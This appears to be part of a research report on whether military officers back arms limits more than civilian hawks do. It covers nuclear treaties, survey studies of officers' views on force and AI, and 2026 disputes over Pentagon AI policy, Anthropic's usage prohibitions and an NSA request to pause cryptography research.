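In 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, and a few of his officers secretly drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how Mikhail Gorbachev took up the plan and announced it in January 1986. On the scale, this counts as "proposed," a step the American chiefs did not reach in any of the ten decisions. But the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. One Soviet general recalled Akhromeyev reasoning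 that, if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would get the full benefit of its advantage in conventional weapons.

The officers who had drafted the plan to abolish all nuclear weapons fought a real limit the next year. The Americans wanted the INF Treaty to cover the SS-23, a newly deployed Soviet missile that had flown only 400 kilometers in tests, below the treaty's threshold of 500. Gorbachev agreed at a meeting in April 1987, and invited Akhromeyev to join only after the subject had changed. The defense minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime." Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square. The military gave way only after months of pressure, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

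In December 2024 Valery Gerasimov, the current chief of the General Staff, called arms control a thing of the past because trust was gone (The Hindu, *Arms control is thing of the past, Russia's top general says*, 2024). Putin made his offer on New START nine months later, so in this case the civilian leader was publicly more open to a limit than the general.

### Counting the rows

Of the nine American decisions where the chiefs' position is known, three clearly fit the claim, three fit it weakly and three do not fit it.

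The chiefs refused limits that would have taken away something they expected to use and could not replace, as with mines in Korea, and limits they had not studied, as with START III. They accepted limits that left their main programs alone or came with money for those programs. How much a limit reduced danger had little to do with their decisions.

Whether the chiefs favored a limit more than the hawks did depended largely on the hawks' position. The chiefs supported both the Moscow Treaty and New START. Hawks welcomed the first, which a Republican administration had negotiated, but most opposed the second, which Obama had signed. In all three clear cases of chiefs favoring a limit more than hawks did, a Democratic president had signed the treaty. Part of what looks like military moderation may therefore be civilian hawks changing their position along party lines while the chiefs' position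 stayed fairly steady.

The chiefs also endorsed every treaty in the table that a president signed and sent to the Senate. It is equally possible from this pattern that the chiefs were deferring to the president or that presidents avoided signing what the chiefs would not accept, as Clinton did with landmines.

The count depends on choices another researcher could make differently. Treating the comprehensive ban of 1963 and Russia's proposed ban on conventional warheads as separate limits would add two refusals and lower the share of clear fits to three of eleven. The result also depends on who counts as a hawk. SALT II is a clear fit if the hawks are Jackson and Garn. But Kissinger told the Senate in 1979 that he could support the treaty only with more military spending, which was close to the chiefs' own position, so SALT II no longer fits if he is the hawk. Counting only those who voted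 against a treaty as hawks would make the claim nearly true by definition.

Nine cases are also too few for statistics. If each were a coin toss, six or more would support the claim about a quarter of the time. The cases are not independent either, since the same institution took part in all of them and Crowe was involved in two. For the decisions since 1995, the evidence of the chiefs' positions is mainly testimony and public letters. The 1963 papers show that such statements can differ widely from what the chiefs wrote to one another a month earlier.

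## Surveys and statistics on whether officers are less hawkish than civilians

Political scientists have compared officers and civilians using data on crises, politicians, heads of state and questionnaire responses. These samples are much larger than a list of treaties, but almost all of the studies measure willingness to use force rather than support for arms control. There are two competing hypotheses. The caution hypothesis, which owes much to Huntington, is that officers are slower than civilians to recommend war because they know how much harm it does. The activism hypothesis, which the offense theorists favor, is that officers have their own reasons to want force used, such as budgets, prestige and a belief that attacking brings an advantage.

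### Advice to presidents in Cold War crises

Richard Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the classic comparison of military and civilian advice, examined 20 American decisions on whether to intervene abroad and 10 on whether to escalate, including Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. For each decision, Betts judged whether the military chiefs or the leading civilians favored more aggressive action. The chiefs as a group were no more eager to intervene than the civilians, and they often disagreed with one another. Once American forces were fighting, the chiefs generally wanted to use more force, sooner and with fewer restrictions.

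Indochina shows both patterns. In 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favored air strikes to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, opposed them because he expected ground troops to follow. In 1965, after President Johnson began bombing North Vietnam, the chiefs pressed for a faster and heavier campaign than he would allow. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits less well, since the chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion while Kennedy chose a blockade.

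Thirty decisions by one country are a small sample, and classifying the advice in them depends on judgment. A chief who tells the president to send either half a million troops or none may want a big war or may be trying to prevent a small one. Betts could use the surrounding record to decide which, but another reader might classify the same advice differently.

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,881 deliberations between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and uses machine learning to estimate how hawkish each adviser was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own leanings. This makes the chiefs' leanings important, but the analysis concerns hawkish advisers in general, so it does not settle whether officers were among the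 hawks.

### Veterans in the American government

Serving officers advise on war but do not decide on it, so Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi studied politicians who had once served. *Speak softly and carry a big stick?* (Gelpi and Feaver, 2002) and their book *Choosing Your Battles* (2004) compare the share of veterans in the U.S. cabinet and House of Representatives with the country's record of militarized disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. The book covers 1816 to 1992.

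As the share of veterans in office rose, the United States became less likely to start disputes, but it used more force in those it did start. Betts found the same pattern among the chiefs, who were reluctant to use force at first but favored heavy force afterwards.

To link veterans to officers, the argument relies on surveys in which veterans' opinions were closer to those of officers than to those of civilians who had never served. Responsible Statecraft (2020), an online magazine that argues for military restraint, notes that service is only one influence on a politician. The Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of North Carolina universities, conducted the main survey. It questioned 2,901 active-duty officers and cadets in 1998 and 1999, according to *Twice the Citizen*, a later study of the same data. The institute also questioned prominent civilians and the general public.

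Officers in the survey were readier to use force for traditional national interests, such as defending an ally. Civilian leaders without military service were readier to use it for purposes such as protecting human rights, and readier to restrict how commanders fought. The gap was large on some missions and absent on others. Asked how many American deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction, which amounted to enforcing an arms limit on another country, senior officers gave an average of about 6,000 and civilian leaders about 19,000. For defending Taiwan against China, both groups gave about 17,500.

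These averages come from a single period, when nearly two thirds of the senior officers called themselves Republicans and a Democratic president had recently sent troops to Haiti and Bosnia. Some of the officers' apparent professional caution could therefore be partisan dislike of his missions, much as civilian hawks changed their view of arms treaties depending on who had signed them.

A weakness of the historical result is that the influence of veterans in office is difficult to separate from other effects of large wars, however many disputes the data contain. The share of veterans in government changes slowly and rises after a large war that put many future politicians in uniform, which happened only a few times between 1816 and 1992. A country that has just fought a large war may also avoid starting disputes because its voters are tired or its enemies are beaten.

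Comparing votes by individual politicians avoids this problem, since veterans and non-veterans face the same war at the same time. Lupton (2017), in *Out of the Service, Into the House*, analyzed an index of votes in the House of Representatives during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Members with military experience were significantly more likely to vote for closer congressional oversight of operations and for limits on troop deployments. Further tests indicated that party did not explain the difference.

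### Generals who rule and leaders who served

American officers work under firm civilian control, and their caution may depend on it. An officer who recommends a war that goes badly can lose his command, while one who recommends against it is rarely blamed. Todd Sechser therefore compared countries in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004), the first statistical test of whether military officers are more cautious than civilian leaders about using force in a crisis. He found that states under military government were more prone to start armed conflicts than states under civilian control. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this does not show how large it was.

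Sechser concluded that civilian control should be central to explaining why states start conflicts. On this view, officers everywhere have strong incentives to favor force, but civilians who can punish failure keep those incentives in check. American officers' caution would then come more from their position than from their training or experience.

Military governments may also face different dangers than civilian ones. Pakistan's generals, for example, have repeatedly ruled a country whose border with India is contested. Kim (2016) argues that military rule is more likely to arise and last in states that face territorial threats, and that these threats explain the fighting. Once he controlled for them, military rule was no longer associated with starting conflicts.

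Kim's finding that military and civilian governments are about equally warlike weakens the activism hypothesis without supporting the caution hypothesis. It also depends on the assumption that territorial threats arise independently of military rulers. If those rulers keep border disputes alive to justify their power, controlling for the disputes removes part of the effect Sechser was trying to measure.

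Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, studied the personal histories of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start militarized disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II, who was in a Guards regiment in peacetime.

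A plausible explanation is that training makes people confident in military force, while combat shows them the harm it does. If so, the caution hypothesis applies to officers who have fought, and an officer corps should be less cautious after a long peace than after a long war. The finding seems to conflict with that of Gelpi and Feaver, who found that having more veterans in office was associated with fewer disputes. But a veteran in an American cabinet or Congress shares decisions with many others, while many of the heads of state in the larger sample were autocrats who faced few checks. Gelpi and Feaver also counted combat veterans together with those who never fought, which can hide a difference between them.

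The studies therefore reach different conclusions largely because they cover different groups. Sechser studies generals who rule, Horowitz and Stam study leaders who have left the military or taken power with it, Gelpi and Feaver study former soldiers who became politicians and answer to voters, and Betts studies military chiefs who advise a civilian president. Of these groups, only Betts's chiefs are in the position from which uniformed leaders comment on an arms limit. American officers see themselves as subordinate to civilians. Feaver and Gelpi report in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* that 93 percent of senior officers in the 1998–99 survey thought civilian control was "absolutely safe and secure" in the United States, compared with 59 percent of civilian leaders.

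The evidence suggests that serving American officers are cautious about starting wars but favor forceful action once a war has begun. It gives no reason to expect the same of a military that governs its country.

### Caution about war and support for arms limits

A person can be reluctant to go to war and still oppose limits on weapons. In November 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave a speech setting six strict conditions for sending American troops into combat, including vital interests at stake and a clear intention to win. The next year, his office wanted to loosen the ABM Treaty. George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought Weinberger's conditions were too restrictive and wanted to use force more readily against terrorists. He would have appeared more hawkish than Weinberger in a survey about intervention, yet he was the administration's leading supporter of arms agreements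 with Moscow.

Like Huntington's cautious officer, Weinberger was slow to recommend war but wanted strong forces in case it came. The chiefs' refusal to give up landmines in 1997 followed the same logic.

Betts found the chiefs more aggressive than civilians once fighting had begun, which is when rules on how a military may use a weapon take effect. If this pattern holds, officers should resist such rules more strongly than their caution about starting a war would suggest. The British chiefs' advice against using gas in 1944 is a counterexample, although they expected German retaliation.

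The House votes that Lupton studied are closer to support for arms limits, because members were voting to restrict military activity. But the restrictions applied to a president's conduct of a particular war and bound only the United States. A comparable test for arms limits would compare senators of the same party with and without military service on treaty votes, such as the 1999 defeat of the comprehensive test ban, though it would still measure veterans rather than serving officers.

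### Trust in military AI among cadets and officers

The survey evidence on officers and AI is recent and mostly about trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, from an adviser described as either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

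The researchers measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, by counting how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice. They counted only the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched this way in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

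Cadets were no better, however, at accepting correct advice from the AI, which both groups rejected in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues point out that this mistake can also kill. In 1988 the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down.

The researchers also asked both groups about AI in general. Each score below is the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

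| Opinion about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | 87.7 | 72.5 |
| It is exciting | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| Its dangers are worrying | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | 6.9 |
| It is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | 26.6 |

Cadets were therefore both more enthusiastic about AI and more worried about its dangers. The cadets had not seen combat, so their caution must come from something else, perhaps the academy's courses on AI or the kind of student who applies.

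The comparison has a serious weakness because the researchers questioned the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. By then, ChatGPT had appeared and many people had seen a chatbot make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter because the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge, which is fair for the task but much less convincing for the opinions in the table. The public sample also scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, no better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77 percent, so the two groups may have approached the exercise differently.

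Senior officers are closer than cadets to the people who advise presidents. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the services choose their future generals and admirals from such officers. Each student read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system that the Army used in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. Nine features varied at random, such as the system's purpose, its precision and how many civilians died, so the average difference in trust between systems with and without a feature measures that feature's effect.

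Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust was lower still when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. Officers did not trust AI more when they read that China or Russia was also using it, which is surprising if fear of falling behind drives military attitudes to AI.

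The American public has similar preferences in some respects. Lushenko reports that other researchers have found that greater accuracy and less machine control raise public support. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) describes three experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how much autonomy a system had and measured support, trust and how much people blamed the drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Because these studies sampled ordinary citizens, they can show whether officers differ from the public but not whether officers differ from civilian hawks.

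Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can support using AI weapons they do not trust, so trust is also a poor guide to what they will approve. Such officers might not ask for any limits. They might instead field the weapon, keep a person watching it and accept some risk, as they do with other unreliable equipment.

### Officers' opinions of limits on AI

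None of these studies compares serving officers' and civilian hawks' views of the same proposed agreement, which is what the claim requires. The closest experimental evidence comes from Lushenko, who described some imaginary systems as unregulated, some as under American rules and some as under international rules. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with none, roughly the same as the difference between full autonomy and shared control. American rules raised it almost as much. Earlier research on the public, which Lushenko cites, had found that regulation made no difference to support, so officers may care about rules more than civilians do.

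Lushenko suggests that outside approval appeals to officers partly because it spreads the blame when something goes wrong. Officers who favored congressional approval for military AI also trusted the technology more, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker. Wanting protection from blame is a different motive from fear of accidents or retaliation. It gives officers a reason to support rules on testing and authorization, which establish who approved a system, but little reason to support a ban.

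Officers trusted an AI weapon system more when rules governed it, and they are more likely to use systems they trust. They were not asked to give up any capability, so the experiment is better evidence of support for oversight than for limits on AI weapons.

In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. The officers had served for 10 to 15 years, and 134 of them, or 69 percent of those invited, replied. Respondents considered whether militaries should restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring, assuming that the law allowed wider uses and that other NATO members had approved them.

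Support for that limit weakened between the two surveys. By the autumn of 2025, most respondents thought that militaries should use AI as widely as possible, arguing that limits would only give the adversary the advantage. Several called the restriction a deliberate weakening of their own forces and preferred to set limits case by case, based on a system's reliability. Many still insisted that a human must make decisions about lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to soldiers.

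The Finnish results are evidence against broad military support for AI restraint, although they concern a limit that Finland would have imposed on itself. The objection about the adversary would not apply to a limit that also bound Russia and that Finland could verify. But some respondents also thought that countries outside the West would develop these uses anyway, so they might have doubted such an agreement. The 2023 and 2025 respondents were different classes, so the change could partly reflect who attended. But it matches the Finnish government's 2025 decision to bring back mines.

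National security specialists in the United States appear more willing to slow down on AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they preferred a balance between speed and safety that leaned toward caution. They disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control over AI before it did serious damage.

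This is the most favorable survey evidence for restraint on the most capable models, as distinct from weapons. But the project set out to question policymakers, military planners and technical experts, and its totals combine officers with civilians, so they provide little evidence about officers in particular. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, describes a gap between the specialists' judgment and what their institutions have done. An officer who privately wants slower development may still serve in a department that is buying AI rapidly.

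## What defense establishments have said and done about limits on AI

The Pentagon had rules on autonomous weapons for a decade before researchers began asking officers about limits on AI. Civilian appointees signed those rules, so evidence of officers' opinions has to come from testimony, speeches and, after retirement, court briefs and petitions. By 2026 new appointees were loosening the rules to adopt AI faster, and serving officers said little about it in public.

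### The Pentagon's own rules

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed a revision in January 2023 while holding the same office. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

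The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that developers test the weapons under realistic conditions. The appropriate level depends on the circumstances. A commander who sends a drone to search open sea for enemy warships may have used enough judgment at launch, even if the drone picks the ship, but the same drone over a city would need closer supervision. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, both before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

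Serving officers have disagreed about the Defense Department's restriction on autonomous weapons. In July 2017 a senator asked General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether the department should keep it. Selva favored keeping it and said it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. The restriction did little to limit the services, however, because they could still develop such weapons with approval. General John Murray, who ran the Army's modernization command, was less sure in 2021. He asked whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions against a swarm of drones, and whether a human had to be involved at all.

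In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI that a civilian advisory board had proposed. The department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that people must be able to notice unintended behavior and switch a system off. The principles guide design and use but do not prohibit any capability.

Officers have been firmest about limiting AI in nuclear decisions. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders but must never make nuclear decisions for them. Civilian leaders have taken a similar position. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 review of nuclear forces to keep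 a human involved in every action critical to a president's nuclear decision, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024. Congress then made it national policy in the defense authorization act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order.

A commander can easily support the nuclear rule because it protects his own place in the chain of command. Cotton also wanted AI to sort warning data faster, so the limit he endorsed covered only the final decision. His position is consistent with wanting to keep control over one's own forces, but it is weak evidence of whether officers would accept a limit that took away something they wanted.

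The nuclear policy is the most secure of these rules because the Pentagon cannot repeal an act of Congress. The weapons rule is less clear. In March, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch argued in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. A strategy memorandum is an unusual way to amend a directive, and the directive's definitions were still disputed that summer. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update.

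### The push for speed in 2026

The January memorandum was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy. Hegseth, a former National Guard major who now holds a civilian office, told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that companies could not forbid uses the law allows.

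Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe two other parts of the strategy. Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. He also required the department to adopt the most capable commercial models within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive its testing rules.

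President Trump reinforced the strategy on June 5 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). He called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeated the one-month deadline for new models. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which means making sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and that its use follows the law. This keeps the vocabulary of the 2020 principles, but Kane and Chaudhry write that Trump named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

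#### Targeting in Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's AI model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the contractor Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry report that the system generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the pace of operations was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Maven can now handle 5,000 targets a day, according to a book on the program that they cite.

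More targets per day affect human control by leaving less time for each decision. If ten teams checked targets around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and less than three at 5,000. A person would still approve every strike, as the rules expect, but would have little time to find a mistake.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was the most senior serving officer to discuss the subject publicly. He said in March that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). Cooper was describing how his command worked during a war, and he did not propose a rule for others. Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI shapes, according to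 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a person can make the final decision and still depend almost entirely on the machine's advice.

#### The testing gap

Older military AI did one task and did not change after the Pentagon fielded it, so one round of tests could be enough. A large commercial model does many tasks, and its maker replaces it every few months. Kane and Chaudhry argue that 30 days is too short to learn how each new model fails, and that operators who do not know this will trust it too much or stop using it. They cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. That test dates from early 2025 and is a poor guide to the error rates of current models, but the wide range supports the point that reliability varies by model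 and task.

The Pentagon's capacity to test AI has not kept up with its adoption of the technology. On May 1 the department increased from one to eight the number of companies whose leading models it allows on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry find no matching increase in evaluators or lawyers. A year earlier, Hegseth had cut the office that oversees operational testing by about half. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects.

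Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of old barriers long overdue and want better testing so that more of the force will use military AI. An officer could agree with both points and still oppose any limit on what AI may do. No serving chief has publicly objected to the 30-day target.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to put a leading AI model on the government's classified networks. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" conflicted with both prohibitions.

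Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a federal appeals court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new term. Amodei refused on February 26. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and the war with Iran started the next day. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

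#### What each side argued

Emil Michael, a civilian under secretary, made most of the department's case. He argued that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and underlying parameters, so the military could not be sure the software would keep working. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch."

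Trump put the objection more bluntly, saying he would not let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. But Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Both remarks appear in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

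If the department wanted neither use, the disagreement was about who decides how the models are used. A contract that forbids any use gives a company some say over operations, which commanders have reason to dislike. Anthropic had reasons to want more than the department's promise to obey the law. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and a secretary can change or waive the directive that regulates them. Amodei also pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing. He said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them.

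#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in San Francisco and Washington because Hegseth had used two laws. The San Francisco case concerned a narrower procurement statute and the wider ban on business with the company. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote of the government's evidence for its actions, "The record is slim." On August 27, she set aside the designation at issue in that case.

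The Washington case concerned a broader law from 2018. In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. It was unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court ruled for the department by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The majority held that the absence of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic retrains Claude for every new version. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its public support of AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate"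 alongside words such as "sabotage" in the same list and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

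The ruling makes it risky for a company to limit military uses of AI by contract. Any limit will have to come from the government, from Congress or from an agreement with other countries. The dispute does not test the claim about officers and hawks, because Hegseth, Michael and Trump are civilians and no serving chief stated a position on the two prohibitions. The theories of military interest suggest that even officers who agreed that the weapons were not ready would have disliked a contractor's veto as much as Hegseth did.

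### What retired officers signed

Many former officers and officials took Anthropic's side, but their requests differ a good deal, and not all of them amount to support for limits on AI.

| Document | Signers | Main request | Asks for limits on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists and public figures, including retired Admiral Mike Mullen | Prohibit superintelligence for now | Yes, the entire text |
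| Letter to Congress, early 2026 | Former defense and intelligence officials, academics and technology experts, including retired officers | Clear policies on the two disputed uses, and criticism of the designation | Yes, on both uses |
| Court brief, March 2026 | 22 former service secretaries and retired senior officers | Block the designation | No |
| Court brief, October 2026 | 17 former national security officials, the best known of them civilians | Rehear the case | No, but one passage questions both uses |

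The March brief comes closest to a statement by the military profession. Its signers included Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former head of the Central Intelligence Agency, and Thad Allen, a retired Coast Guard admiral. The former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force who also signed had been civilian appointees. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), the signers argued that "civilian political leadership" was misusing national security powers to punish a company, that such actions harm a military grounded in the rule of law, and that technology firms would become reluctant to work with the Pentagon. They also warned, according to Newsday, that suddenly removing a widely used tool could endanger troops in combat.

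All of these arguments concern the fair treatment of contractors and the limits of executive power, so someone who supported autonomous weapons could have signed the brief. The arguments about readiness even weigh against restraint, because the signers wanted the forces to have "the latest, most effective technology."

The October brief has slightly more on AI. Its signers included Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers to Democratic presidents. They argued mainly that the designation was a pretext and would threaten every defense contractor. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one passage in which they wrote that the department had not explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how autonomous weapons would fit its commitment to international law.

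The letter to Congress is better evidence of support for limits. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* reports that the signers asked the armed services committees to set clear rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and said that prohibiting fully autonomous lethal weapons was consistent with the laws of war. Hayden signed this letter too, as did Donald Arthur, a retired Navy vice admiral. Shanahan, by then retired, wrote in February that Anthropic's two prohibitions seemed reasonable and that no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous weapon. He had run Project Maven when Google's employees protested it in 2018, so he had no record of siding with technology companies against the Pentagon.

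#### Admiral Mullen and superintelligence

Mike Mullen, who endorsed New START while he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2007 to 2011, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Mullen's signature is the clearest case of a former chief supporting restraint on the most capable models, rather than rules for weapons.

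One retired officer signed the superintelligence statement, but no serving chief has endorsed it. The retired officer had no program to protect and would have lost nothing under the ban. The retired officers who asked President Clinton to give up landmines in 1996 were in the same position, and the serving chiefs rejected their advice the next year.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Much internet security depends on mathematical problems that would take too long to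 solve. AI models had begun to find weaknesses in that mathematics.

Later reports widened the story. In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, two unnamed sources said that Google had paused too, and one said Anthropic had held back such work since October. The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering:

- government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
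- limits on how far commercial users can search for weaknesses with AI
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) says it is unclear whether all the companies complied with the pause. He reports that the companies had not broken modern encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

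OpenAI and Anthropic answered on December 5 with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The signatories did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA. They instead endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

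#### Safety or secrecy?

The NSA asked for clearances and a first look at the research because it wanted secrecy. These conditions would put the research under government control without ending it, and the NSA could still use what it learned. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Supporting a limit that binds companies and leaves the agency in charge is similar to an armed service supporting a cap on another service's program.

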